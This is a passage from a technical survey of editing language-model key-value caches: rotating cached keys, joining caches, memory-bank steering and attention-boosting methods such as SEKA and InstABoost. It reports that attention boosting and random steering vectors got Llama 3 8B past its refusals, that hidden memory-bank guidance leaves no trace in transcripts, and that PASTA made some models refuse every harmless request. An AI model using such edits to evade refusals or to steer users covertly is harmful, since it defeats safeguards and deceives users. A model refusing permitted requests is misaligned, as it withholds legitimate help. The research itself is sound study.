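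The size of the edit also needs to be controlled. A strength of 1 is not equivalent for keys and values, because the two difference vectors have different lengths and affect the output differently. Belitsky and colleagues kept the strength at or below 0.4 when they edited one token's key, and the model still worked. A fair comparison would raise the key strength gradually from zero.

### Turning a moved key to its new position

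When the trouble does come from a changed position, the remedy is exact and cheap. A program can undo the old rotation and apply the new one. *Compression Does Not End at Selection* (2026) does this for a key that moves from position *p* to position *p′*:

$$K'=R_{p'}R_p^{-1}K=R_{p'-p}K,\qquad V'=V$$

Unnikrishnan explains that the rotation needed to move a cached key depends only on the distance moved, so a key cached at position 50 needs the rotation for 1,000 tokens to be used at position 1,050. The same formula works for a steering difference. *Jet-Long* (2026) adds that position must enter the key purely as a rotation. If the model also scaled keys by an amount that depended on their position, the program would have to recompute them from the unrotated vectors.

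*Compression Does Not End at Selection* uses the method after a program has discarded most of a long cache. The remaining keys have large gaps between their positions, and rotating the keys closes these gaps. This edits the keys in a way that changes the attention weights but not the content of any entry. The paper argues that it can improve how the model matches queries to the remaining entries.

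Rotating a key can't update its content, which still reflects the preceding tokens as they were before the edit. *PatchKV* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by replacing a passage in the middle of long prompts and comparing the old cache entries for the unchanged text after it with newly computed ones.

| Cosine similarity to the correct entry | Just after the replaced passage | At the end of the text |
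|---|---|---|
| Keys, turned to the new position | 0.90–0.94 | 0.994–0.997 |
| Values | 0.68–0.75 | 0.97–0.99 |

The ranges cover three models with 9 to 70 billion parameters. Right after the replaced passage, even the turned keys were noticeably out of date, and the values were worse. The keys' higher scores may partly reflect a large constant shared by all the keys in a head, which would make any two look similar.

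When Yang and colleagues recomputed only the entries near the replaced passage, the model's continuation exactly matched the one from a fully recomputed cache in only 81% to 87% of cases. Also recomputing the distant entries that received the most attention raised this to between 95% and 97%. Recomputing the same number of random entries instead gave 81% to 89%. An entry that has hardly changed can evidently still matter if the model attends to it heavily.

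Rotating a steering edit to match its new position corrects its angle, but its content may still be wrong. The difference between two keys reflects the texts that produced them, and adding it to a key in an unrelated text assumes that it means the same thing there. Value edits depend equally on this assumption.

### Joining caches built separately

A developer who has stored a separate cache for each document might want to load two at once. Pustovit tested this on 200 questions whose answers require combining facts. When the model processed all the text together, it answered 84.0% correctly. When Pustovit joined two separately computed caches end to end, with both starting at position 0, accuracy fell to 78.0%. Computing the second cache with the first already loaded raised it to 84.5%.

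Pustovit attributes the loss of 6 points, or 12 questions, to the broken positions. Two caches that both start at position 0 do give the model wrong distances. If each is 100 tokens long and the question starts at position 200, every token of the second document appears 100 tokens further away than it should, and at the same distance as some token of the first. But the repair also loaded the first cache before processing the second document, so the second document's tokens could attend to the first, which probably helps with questions that combine the two. Rotating the second cache's keys by the length of the first, without recomputing anything, would separate the two effects.

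A misplaced rotation doesn't automatically destroy coherence. Every key in the second cache was in the wrong position, possibly by a hundred tokens or more, and the model still answered most of the questions. However, a uniform shift keeps the distances within the document correct, so it is less disruptive than an edit that mixes two positions in one key.

Other systems for joining caches correct both position and content. CacheTune, described in *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026), stores keys before rotation and rotates them only once their positions in the new prompt are set. It also recomputes some of the tokens so that their cached states can include information from the other documents.

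Unnikrishnan's KVBoost measures which entries would change most in the new context and recomputes about 15% of the prompt's tokens. On 1,000 questions about bugs in code, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights scored 99.2% with this method and 99.1% with full recomputation, and KVBoost cut the time before it started answering from 639 milliseconds to 142. However, each prompt began with the shared code, followed by the question. Much of the reuse was therefore of an identical opening, which needs no correction, so the test provides little evidence about text that has moved.

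### Editing keys before the rotation

Another advantage of working on keys before rotation is that their structure is simpler. If every token had the same key before rotation, one vector would describe them all. Rotation would give each position its own version of that vector, and describing the set would take many more directions.

Krishnan and Schulz compressed the keys of 1,024 tokens in Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. At the same amount of storage, the error was 41% to 64% higher for post-RoPE keys than for pre-RoPE keys. In Mistral, the eight strongest patterns across tokens accounted for 82.5% of the keys' energy before rotation and 65.3% after it. Rotation spreads the keys' structure over more directions, but it doesn't enlarge an error, because turning two vectors together leaves the distance between them unchanged.

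A steering vector uses a single direction for many tokens. The compression results suggest that one direction captures more of what keys have in common before rotation than after it, though Krishnan and Schulz didn't test steering.

*CarrierKV* comes closer to comparing the same arithmetic before and after the rotation. It subtracts an average key from all the keys before compressing them to 4 bits, to save precision for the part that varies. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and the table shows how much compression raised it with 32,000 tokens of context.

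| Model | Nothing subtracted | Average subtracted after rotation | Average subtracted before rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.917 | 0.688 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.503 | 0.420 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.564 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.363 | 0.508 | 0.119 |

Subtracting before rotation worked better in all four models, and in two of them subtracting afterwards was worse than doing nothing. An average taken after rotation mixes keys that the model has rotated by different amounts, much like the averaged steering vector above.

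Adding the same vector to every key before RoPE changes each key's score by an amount that depends on its distance from the query. If the vector is added after the rotation, the proof of Torop and colleagues still applies and the attention weights stay the same. In the fastest-rotating pair, with a query of (1, 0), adding (2, 0) to every unrotated key adds 2 to the dot product for the current token and subtracts 1.98 from the dot product for the token three places back.

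Trained models seem to use this effect. In Qwen3-4B, the constant that all keys share makes 95% of query heads favour keys one to eight tokens away, by more than 0.5 in score. Adding a constant steering vector to unrotated keys alters this preference, so an edit meant to change the model's style could also change how far back its heads attend.

Storing keys before rotation also slows generation, because the program must rotate every cached key each time the model generates a token. A steering method can avoid this by rotating the edit instead, once for each position, which gives the same result. The extra work is harder to avoid for methods that keep a bank of pre-RoPE keys and insert them at whatever position a prompt requires.

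### Models that rotate only some coordinates

Some models leave part of each key unrotated, and an edit to that part works the same way at every position. In the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, for example, ten layers attend to the whole text, and the model rotates only 128 of the 512 entries in each of their keys. The other 50 layers use ordinary RoPE and attend only to the last 1,024 tokens (Bainsla, 2026, *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*).

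In these ten layers the model also computes the key from the value. It normalises a vector *y* to get the value, multiplies each entry by a fixed weight *w*, and rotates a quarter of the result:

$$v=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(y),\qquad k=\mathrm{RoPE}(w\odot v)$$

For the 384 unrotated entries, the key is the value times *w*. Ordinary serving programs still store the two separately, so a researcher can edit the value without changing the key. No text could produce the resulting pair, because in these layers the value and the position determine the key.

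Bainsla stores the 384 shared numbers only once, which reduces each cache entry from 1,024 numbers to 640. In a test of 432 questions, two final answers differed from those of the unmodified program, which is within that program's normal variation. In this smaller cache, changing a shared number changes both the key and the value. Pustovit's method of editing values while protecting keys would work only on the 128 numbers in each value that are stored separately from the key.

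DeepSeek's latent attention separates content from position more completely. Tripathi, Kumar and Khan (2026), in *Grouped Value Attention*, explain the reason. The cache stores one compressed vector per token, from which learned matrices could rebuild the keys of every head. To save work, the program folds these matrices into the query instead. RoPE prevents this, because the rotation comes between the query and the matrix and is different for every cached token. DeepSeek therefore gives each key a large part without rotation and a short rotated part that all the heads share. The score is the sum of the two:

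$$q\cdot k=q_{\text{content}}\cdot k_{\text{content}}+q_{\text{position}}\cdot k_{\text{position}}$$

A researcher could edit the stored content vector without accounting for rotation angles. But the model derives every head's content keys and values from this vector, so one edit would change both what later tokens attend to and what they receive.

Tripathi and colleagues' design has the same property. It stores only values and a short positional key and computes the content keys from the values with a learned matrix. In models with 350 million parameters, it matched the accuracy of ordinary attention (44.35% against 44.36%) with a cache 45% to 47% smaller. If designs like these spread, it will become harder to steer a model by editing values alone, regardless of why keys are fragile.

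Gemma 4 would also allow a cleaner test of the rotation than comparing two different models. A researcher could take key differences at one position and add them at another, making edits of equal size to either 128 rotated entries or 128 unrotated ones in the same layer. Editing the rotated entries should do much more damage than editing the unrotated ones if Pustovit's explanation is right, and about the same damage if softmax is the cause.

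## Storing guidance as extra cache entries in selected layers

A steering edit to a cached key can damage an entry that the model still needs. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the cached conversation unchanged and add new entries beside it. The new keys and values come from a written reminder, such as a description of a personality, and only some layers can attend to them. The method usually steered models better than CAA, but its results against an ordinary prompt were mixed.

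Adding new cache entries can work when changing existing ones fails. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) tested what happens when one value in a long prompt changes. When only the cached entries for that value were replaced, the model still based its decision on the old value unless it reasoned step by step first. As in Zhou and colleagues' tests, later entries still contained the old information. Appending a correction to the cache worked with or without step-by-step reasoning.

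### From a reminder to a bank

For an assertive style, the reminder asks for direct recommendations, explicit trade-offs and concrete next steps. Liu and colleagues put this text into several templates. One gives the description by itself, while others present it as a set of internal principles or a hidden steering note. The model reads each version, and the program records the residual stream at every token, usually discarding the template's own tokens. At each selected layer, it normalises the recorded activation *h* and multiplies it by the model's own key and value matrices:

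$$k=W_K\,\mathrm{Norm}(h),\qquad v=W_V\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)$$

Each key-value pair is called a slot, and the slots from all the versions together form a memory bank. Apart from the rotation for position, these are the keys and values that the model would cache if the same text were in its prompt. Building a bank takes only a few runs of the model and, unlike learning a prefix, requires no training.

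The program stores the keys before rotation and compares them with unrotated queries. Every slot therefore acts as if it were at the current token's position, however long the conversation has become. A developer can swap banks mid-conversation without recalculating positions. The order of the slots doesn't affect the attention scores, but each slot still reflects the words before it in the reminder because the model read them in order when it built the bank.

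Keeping every slot at distance zero may also give the bank an advantage in models whose heads attend more to nearby tokens, as most of Qwen3-4B's do. Liu and colleagues don't compare this choice with other distances or with keys stored after rotation.

### Choosing layers and heads

Before steering, the program runs some calibration prompts to find heads whose queries match the reminder. It uses a target bank for the desired behaviour and a reference bank for the opposite behaviour. Each head gets a score:

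$$a=\max_j\frac{q\cdot k_j^{+}}{\sqrt d}-\max_j\frac{q\cdot k_j^{-}}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $k^{+}$ and $k^{-}$ are keys in the target and reference banks. If a head's best match scores 5 in the target bank and 3 in the reference bank, *a* is 2. The program averages this over the calibration prompts and keeps the best heads in each layer. It then ranks the layers by those heads' scores and keeps the best ones. The selection stays fixed during testing.

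In Llama 3.1 8B, the program selects individual heads. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the other model Liu and colleagues tested, it selects groups of eight heads because each layer has 32 query heads but only four sets of keys and values.

A high score means that a head would attend to the bank, but this attention may not change the model's answer. Choosing heads may also have mattered less than choosing layers. In one example, the program kept 24 units in six layers. The behaviour scores reported with this example closely match Qwen's, and Qwen has only four groups per layer, so the program probably kept every head in those six layers.

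### How the bank and the conversation share attention

If the program simply appended the bank to the cache, the bank's share of attention would shrink as the conversation grew. If every token and slot had the same score, a bank of 100 slots would get 50% of the attention alongside 100 tokens of conversation, but only 10% alongside 900.

Liu and colleagues prevent this by treating the conversation as a bank too and giving each bank a strength based on its average slot:

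$$\beta_b=\log\left(\frac{1}{M_b}\sum_{m=1}^{M_b}e^{s_m}\right)+c_b$$

$M_b$ is the number of slots, $s_m$ is the score of slot *m*, and $c_b$ is an optional boost. Softmax turns these strengths into each bank's share of attention, and the head then divides that share among the bank's slots in the usual way. In the example above, the memory bank now gets 50% of the attention whether the conversation has 100 tokens or 900. A boost of 2.3 raises its share to about 91%.

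The Qwen program uses a simplified version, in which one stand-in score represents the whole conversation.

In Liu and colleagues' examples for warm and formal styles, the bank took about 91% of the attention in the selected heads, leaving about 9% for what the user had written. Heads in other layers could still attend to the conversation normally.

For some tasks, the program also keeps the reference bank during generation. It boosts the target bank more when the query matches that bank better, and weakens the reference bank more when the query matches the reference bank better. But attention weights can't be negative, so a head can't subtract the unwanted style. In a switch from a dismissive style to an anxious one, 12.6% of the attention in the selected heads still went to the bank describing the dismissive style.

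### How much storage it saves

A prompt of $T$ tokens takes up space in all $L$ layers. A bank of $S$ slots takes up space only in the $L_{\text{ctrl}}$ layers that use it. The ratio of the two is:

$$\frac{L\,T}{L_{\text{ctrl}}\,S}$$

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers. If five of them use the bank, and the bank has as many slots as the prompt has tokens, the prompt takes 48/5 = 9.6 times as much storage as the bank.

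In practice, banks can be much larger than the reminder because they contain several versions of it. The banks for warm and formal styles had 498 and 474 slots in each of six layers. In a 48-layer model, each bank takes as much storage as a prompt of about 60 tokens, so a short style instruction would take less storage as a prompt.

Liu and colleagues report much larger storage savings for long guidance, by a factor of up to 118 on physics problems. Placing the bank in five layers would account for only a factor of 9.6, so the bank would also need to have about one slot for every 12 tokens in the prompt. They attribute the rest to compression, but their recipe keeps a slot for each token of the reminder, so it is unclear how the bank gets so small. They also calculated storage instead of measuring memory use or speed. In practice, a prompt may use less memory than the formula suggests, because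 serving programs can share one cached copy among conversations that open with the same instructions.

### Personality questionnaires and open-ended answers

In the first test, the researchers steered the models towards each of the Big Five personality traits and asked them to answer a 50-item questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. The drift-adjusted score is the change in the target trait minus the average absolute change in the other four.

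| Model and method | Change in target trait | Change in other traits | Drift-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt | 1.10 | 0.455 | 0.645 |
| Llama, CAA | 0.30 | 0.115 | 0.185 |
| Llama, memory bank | 0.98 | 0.205 | 0.775 |
| Qwen, prompt | 0.88 | 0.525 | 0.355 |
| Qwen, CAA | 0.20 | 0.085 | 0.115 |
| Qwen, memory bank | 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.270 |

The prompt changed the target trait more in both models. The bank won on Llama because it disturbed the other traits less, so the result depends on how heavily we weight this drift. If we halve the weight, the prompt and the bank are almost tied, at 0.87 and 0.88.

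The bank causes less drift even after accounting for its weaker steering. For each point of change in the target trait, the other traits changed by 0.21 points on Llama and 0.33 on Qwen, compared with 0.38 and 0.43 for CAA and 0.41 and 0.60 for the prompt.

The effects also differ widely between traits, which the averages don't show. The prompt raised Llama's extraversion by 1.9 points, but the bank raised it by only 0.2. In both models, the prompt had better drift-adjusted scores for extraversion and neuroticism, and the bank had better scores for the other three traits.

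The second test used open-ended requests, such as a reply to someone nervous about an interview. GPT-4o-mini rated the traits in each answer from 1 to 5. The generation-adjusted score again subtracts drift from the change in the target trait. Liu and colleagues report drift of almost 1 even for the unsteered models, so drift can't just mean change from the unsteered model. The table therefore also shows the gain over no steering.

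| Method | Llama score | Llama gain | Qwen score | Qwen gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.984 | 0 | −0.808 | 0 |
| Prompt | −0.524 | 0.460 | 0.260 | 1.068 |
| CAA | −0.874 | 0.110 | −0.926 | −0.118 |
| Memory bank | −0.602 | 0.382 | 0.440 | 1.248 |

This time the prompt did better on Llama and the bank did better on Qwen, the reverse of the questionnaire results. Qwen's average trait scores are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that they are based on only about six answers per trait, compared with about 24 for Llama.

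Steering with a bank did little harm to general ability. With banks for six styles, Qwen answered 94% to 96% of 200 GSM8K questions correctly, compared with about 97% without steering. With the styles in a prompt, it scored 91% to 96%.

### Changing style during a conversation

A bank should be especially useful when the guidance changes. Liu and colleagues wrote 204 conversations of 8, 16 or 24 turns, in which the user asks for a new style partway through. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies that followed the request. Alignment is the new style's score minus the old style's. Quality is the average rating for usefulness, specificity, relevance and avoidance of generic advice.

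On Qwen, the reported alignment was 0.816 with an updated bank and 0.438 with a prompt written at the start. Quality fell from 8.54 to 7.75. The comparison is uneven because the researchers updated the bank for the new style but left the old prompt in place. They also tried replacing the prompt, but treated that as a separate check because it adds visible text.

The more detailed results, for six style changes at three lengths, are less favourable to the bank. The last two columns are unweighted averages of those 18 results.

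| Qwen | Reported alignment | Reported quality | Average alignment | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the start | 0.438 | 8.54 | 0.39 | 8.49 |
| CAA | 0.526 | 8.44 | 0.81 | 8.35 |
| Memory bank | 0.816 | 7.75 | 0.75 | 6.81 |
| Replaced prompt | – | – | 0.84 | 8.08 |

Each style change had nearly the same number of conversations, so weighting can't explain gaps as large as those for CAA's alignment and the bank's quality. In the detailed results, replacing the prompt gave slightly better alignment and much better quality than the bank, and CAA beat the bank on both measures.

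The bank's quality was worst when one style was dismissive and the other anxious. In 24-turn conversations that changed from dismissive to anxious, it fell to 3.98, compared with 6.99 for a replaced prompt. Some loss is expected because anxious or dismissive replies are often less useful, but replacing the prompt changed the style slightly more and reduced quality much less. The selected heads may have attended too little to the user's messages.

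On Llama, CAA had the highest alignment (1.554), followed by the bank (1.516) and the initial prompt (1.178). The bank had the lowest quality (7.00).

In another test, the researchers inserted a long passage in the opposite style before the conversation. On Qwen, the anxious prompt's persistence score fell from 5.59 to 4.88 out of 10 as the passage grew from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, ending about the same as with no steering. The bank scored higher, at 6.21, though again with lower quality. Liu and colleagues argue that a prompt, unlike a bank, has to compete with the new text. But on Llama, the dismissive prompt's score rose from 7.62 to 8.45 with longer passages, while the bank scored only about 4. The bank's advantage over a prompt evidently depends on the model.

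### Guidance for physics and mathematics

A bank can also store guidance too complex for one steering vector. Problem-solving advice can be several paragraphs long, and in *Steer Like the LLM*, a method with one direction per layer performed poorly even on some format instructions.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to turn a few solved problems per subject into general advice, without answers, equations or numerical constants. For quantum mechanics, the advice is to decide first whether the question concerns allowed states, change over time or measurement. They gave Qwen the advice for each subject as a prompt or a bank, and tested the model on up to 100 questions in each of six physics subjects, with and without its thinking mode. GPT-5.5 graded each answer three times and could give partial credit.

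| Average score | No guidance | Prompt | Memory bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, without thinking | 67.5% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Physics, with thinking | 80.3% | 81.2% | 82.9% |
| Physics overall | 73.9% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| HARDMath | 60.8% | 67.3% | 63.8% |

The bank beat the prompt in 10 of the 12 combinations of subject and mode. The gain is small but probably not due to chance. If the two were equally good and the combinations were independent, the bank would win at least 10 of them about 2% of the time.

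In Liu and colleagues' results on HARDMath, a set of applied mathematics problems, the prompt beat the bank by 3.5 points, although they claim the opposite in their abstract. On polynomial roots, the prompt scored 22 of 63 points and the bank 15. On differential equations, the bank scored 14 of 54 and the prompt 11. The researchers suggest that a prompt works better when the exact wording of the advice matters.

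Loos and Eberle's *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) gives a reason to expect only modest gains in ability. They fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks and copied the fine-tuned models' caches into the original models. Habits such as answering in German usually carried over, tendencies such as sycophancy largely did, and skills such as extracting data into JSON mostly didn't. A cache may be able to bring out what a model can already do but not supply a skill it lacks. A memory bank comes from the unmodified model, so it is even less likely to supply new skills.

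### Text in a state that no text produces

Memory Inception lies between prompting and activation steering. As with a prompt, its content comes from readable text, and a new query can attend to some slots and not others. But the bank adds entries to only a few of Qwen's 48 layers, while a prompt adds them to all of them. The bank also holds several copies of the reminder at the same distance from every query, and its share of attention doesn't shrink just because the conversation grows.

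Therefore, no prompt could reproduce the full internal state. If the bank isn't in the first layer, the argument about Pustovit's value edits also applies. Only the original text matches the first layer's keys, and without the bank, that text produces different entries in later layers.

The behaviour is much less unusual, since a prompt with the same guidance came close to the bank's score or beat it in most of these tests. The clearest exception is the low drift on questionnaires, but Liu and colleagues tried only one kind of prompt there. Adding an instruction to leave the other traits unchanged might have narrowed the gap.

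The guidance doesn't appear in the transcript, so someone reading the conversation can't tell it was there. Liu and colleagues warn that a developer could use this to influence users covertly, and recommend logging access to the banks and disclosing the steering.

### Whether the choice of layers matters

Liu and colleagues tested how many of Qwen's layers need a bank. One layer was enough to raise agreeableness, and the score levelled off by ten layers. For neuroticism, the generation-adjusted score stayed negative with fewer than ten layers, though that could still be an improvement on the unsteered model's −0.96. Attaching a bank to ten layers halves the ideal storage ratio from 9.6 to 4.8, so the storage savings are smaller for traits that are harder to steer.

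This experiment shows that some guidance works when stored in only some layers, but not that the program picks the right ones. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully test how many layers to use or which ones. The most useful comparison would put the same bank in the same number of randomly chosen layers. Putting it in every layer would show whether selective placement reduces drift or only saves storage.

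Other experiments give better evidence that the choice of layers matters. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play a terse nurse, then replaced its cached entries with those from a run in which it played an anxious programming student. Replacing the entries in layers 1 to 8 produced none of the student's typical phrases. Layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 per 100 words, with fairly varied wording, while layers 21 to 31 produced 10.5, with far more repetition. Replacing the entries in every layer produced the most, 24.8, but also loops such as "three months, three months, three months".

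These results come from one pair of characters and ten short answers per condition. The replaced entries also carried information about what the student had said as well as the student's personality. Still, the best range overlaps the middle third of layers where Pustovit's value edits worked, and Liu and colleagues' program selected layers 12 to 22 of 48 for warm and formal styles.

The top layers seem to need something to attend to, but little of the prompt's actual content. Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, replaced the cached prompt in the top six layers of Qwen3-4B with entries from a prompt that had the same chat template but only filler text from the user. Accuracy on GSM8K was 88%, against 90% with the real prompt. Setting the same entries to zero lowered it to 48%. Replacing the content in lower layers did much more harm. Storing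 a reminder in every layer therefore probably wastes some space, although the best layers for a personality may differ from those for a mathematics problem.

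## Editing keys and queries to redirect attention

Researchers can change how a model attends to the text it already has, rather than giving it new entries through a memory bank, by editing the keys of chosen tokens or the queries matched against them. Enlarging the keys of one highlighted sentence made Qwen3-8B follow a correction in its prompt 99% of the time, up from 39%. Qwen3-8B uses rotary position embeddings, so key edits can work even in a model that has them. Query edits can change a model's behaviour more broadly, but they often pull attention away from facts the model needs.

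### Enlarging the keys of highlighted text

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, introduced SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), which makes a model attend more to a passage that the user has marked. In selected heads, it replaces the key *k* of each marked token with:

$$k' = k + gPk$$

The matrix *P* keeps the part of the key that lies in certain directions and discards the rest. The gain *g* sets how much of that part to add back to the key. The edit therefore multiplies that part by 1 + *g* and leaves the rest of the key unchanged.

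Suppose a key has two entries, *P* keeps only the first, and *g* is 1. The key (3, 4) becomes (6, 4). Its dot product with the query (1, 0) rises from 3 to 6, its dot product with (0, 1) stays at 4, and its dot product with (−1, 1) falls from 1 to −2. So a marked token gains attention from queries that match the enlarged part of its key, and can lose attention from others.

Li and colleagues edit keys because each key belongs to one token, whereas changing a query would alter the attention scores of all the tokens.

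### Learning the directions and choosing the heads

To find directions related to relevance, the researchers had GPT-4o write 100 short examples. One contains the sentence "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds." The positive prompt has a question about the manager before this sentence, the negative prompt has a question about a climate model before it, and the neutral prompt has only the sentence. The researchers recorded the keys for the answer, "capital", in all three prompts. The question has to come first because the causal mask prevents later text from affecting these keys.

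For each head, they stack the *n* neutral keys into a table *h* and the positive keys into a table $h^{+}$, and compute:

$$\Omega^{+}=\frac{h^{\top}h^{+}}{n}=USV^{\top},\qquad P^{+}=U_{\text{top}}U_{\text{top}}^{\top}$$

The entries of $\Omega^{+}$ measure how strongly each number in the neutral keys goes together with each number in the positive ones. The second step, singular value decomposition, sorts the directions in this matrix from strongest to weakest. The researchers keep enough of the strongest to cover a chosen share of the total, between 70% and 99.8% in their experiments. They build another matrix, $P^{-}$, from the weakest directions for the negative prompts, and average the two edits:

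$$k'=k+\frac{g^{+}P^{+}k+g^{-}P^{-}k}{2}$$

In 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, the best setting for $g^{-}$ was zero, which removes the negative part altogether.

A direction can be strong in $\Omega^{+}$ just because all keys share it. *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the matrix for irrelevant questions from the one for relevant questions before looking for directions, so anything common to both cancels. This concern seems justified, since CarrierKV found that one constant vector makes up most of the squared length of a head's keys. SEKA's strongest direction may well be close to that constant.

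SEKA edits only heads whose keys respond to the question. It averages the distance between each head's positive and negative keys and selects the heads where this average exceeds a threshold. These heads are mostly in the middle and later layers. The threshold needs tuning. When Ge and colleagues lowered it from 0.12 to 0.06 in one test, SEKA's accuracy dropped by about 3%, because the edit then applied at full strength to heads that hardly respond to relevance. PRISM-Δ edits such heads more weakly, and its accuracy varied by only 0.6% over a wider range of thresholds.

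### Following a correction in the prompt

Li and colleagues tested SEKA on three tasks. CounterFact prompts contain an old fact and a new one, for example that a man "previously" worked in London and "currently" works in Berlin. The score is the percentage of prompts for which the model gives the new answer's first token a higher probability than the old one's. In Bias in Bios, the model reads a biography and has to name the person's occupation, which is in the first sentence. In the pronoun task, the model has to rewrite a biography, replacing "he" or "she" with "they", and the score also depends on how much of the original text it keeps.

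The researchers compared SEKA with putting asterisks around the highlighted text, and with PASTA, an earlier method that reduces attention to everything else.

| Qwen3-8B | No steering | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 39.04 | 56.24 | 92.70 | 99.08 |
| Bias in Bios | 76.08 | 80.60 | 86.32 | 88.74 |
| Pronouns (all forms) | 97.84 | 97.84 | 98.72 | 98.26 |

SEKA helped most on CounterFact, where the model had to override what it learned in training. The pronoun task left little room for improvement, and PASTA did slightly better there. Asterisks are a weak prompting baseline, though. A plain instruction to rely on the current fact might also have worked, so these results don't show that SEKA can produce behaviour that prompting can't.

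The researchers then replaced the learned directions with random ones, both with and without selecting heads.

| Qwen3-4B | No steering | SEKA | Random directions, selected heads | Random directions, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 45.00 | 99.02 | 94.96 | 86.12 |
| Bias in Bios | 79.84 | 91.02 | 86.62 | 71.76 |
| Pronouns (all forms) | 90.52 | 93.26 | 88.66 | 36.95 |

The unsteered model scored 90.52 on the pronoun task. Random directions reduced the score to 36.95 when applied in all heads, but only to 88.66 when applied in the selected heads, so choosing the heads evidently prevented most of the damage. Random directions also achieved most of the gain on CounterFact, so in this model, enlarging almost any part of the highlighted keys is enough to draw attention to them. The learned directions mattered much more in Gemma 3 12B, which scored 98.86 on CounterFact with them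 and 63.08 with random ones. The researchers didn't test learned directions in all heads, which would show how much the choice of heads matters when the directions are good.

Editing attention can improve accuracy but make the output less fluent. When Ge and colleagues ran SEKA on Bias in Bios with Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 90.9%, but the fluency score fell from 4.64 to 3.68. PRISM-Δ reached 92.4% with a fluency of 4.13. When they edited only the values in the same way, accuracy was 82.4% and fluency didn't fall. Adding value edits to key edits didn't improve accuracy. Values were the safer target for changing coding style in Pustovit's tests, but editing keys is far more effective for making a model attend to a sentence.

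SEKA can also help with long prompts, where models often overlook information in the middle. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer. Highlighting only the middle passages made the models much better at finding answers there. Highlighting all 30 didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it slightly worse, so a user needs some idea of where the answer is.

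### Changing the attention scores instead

PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost change the attention scores, not the keys. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare et al., 2025) describes all three as adding a number to the scores of some tokens before softmax. This multiplies those tokens' weights by a factor before all the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

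PASTA multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by a small number, such as 0.01, in selected heads. InstABoost, which Guardieiro and colleagues introduced, multiplies the weight of every marked token by the same factor in all heads. SpotLight, from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, also works in all heads but adapts to how much attention the marked text already gets. If its share is ψ and the target share is higher, SpotLight adds this number to each marked token's score:

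$$B=\log\frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi}$$

If the share already meets the target, SpotLight does nothing. Otherwise, the new share ends up between $\psi_{\text{target}}/(1+\psi_{\text{target}})$ and $\psi_{\text{target}}$, because the weights must still add up to one. The table shows how the same instruction's share would change in three heads that start with different shares.

| Method | Initial share 0.1% | Initial share 5% | Initial share 50% |
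|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, factor 0.01 | 9% | 84% | 99% |
| SpotLight, target 20% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| InstABoost, factor 4 | 0.4% | 17% | 80% |

SpotLight makes the largest change in the head that originally gave the instruction almost no attention. If that head normally finds details in the user's question, a sixth of its attention now goes to the instruction instead. InstABoost barely affects such a head.

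This may explain why SpotLight can make a model focus too much on its instructions. Guardieiro and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to sound sad and asked it to define art. With a target of 20%, the model gave a sad answer, but with 40% it wrote about being sad and never mentioned art. Kang and Kim found that a target of 30% hurt performance in their own version of SpotLight, so they used 10%, as Venkateswaran and Contractor did.

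Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight at 10% on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, using seven models with 3 to 72 billion weights. On average, the models followed every instruction in a prompt 43% of the time without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight. In a test of refusals, PASTA made two of the models refuse every harmless request.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared the three methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B. The table gives the percentage of successes.

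| Type of task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persona | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Question answering | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

InstABoost was the most consistent, but the tuning favoured it. The researchers chose its factor from a range of 1 to 20. A factor of 1 is the same as using the instruction alone, so InstABoost could hardly do much worse than that. PASTA, by contrast, used one fixed setting for every task.

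These methods strengthen whatever text someone marks, including harmful instructions. In the jailbreaking test, an instruction to answer harmful requests never worked by itself, but it worked in 59.4% of cases with InstABoost. Adding a random steering vector to the activations worked in 82.5% of cases, so getting past this model's refusals doesn't take a precise edit.

Unlike PASTA, SEKA works with fast attention programs such as FlashAttention, which compute attention in small blocks to avoid storing the full table of attention weights. PASTA has to build that table, which has about 19 million entries per head for a prompt of 4,362 tokens. SEKA doesn't need it because it changes the keys before attention is computed.

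With prompts of that average length, Qwen3-8B took 0.55 seconds per prompt without steering. SEKA added 0.03 seconds and PASTA added 1.03. For a batch of ten prompts, SEKA used an extra 0.03 GB of memory and PASTA an extra 23 GB. SEKA chooses its heads in a minute or two, while PASTA's original search takes about two hours. Li and colleagues didn't compare SEKA with SpotLight or InstABoost, so it is unclear which of the three is most accurate.

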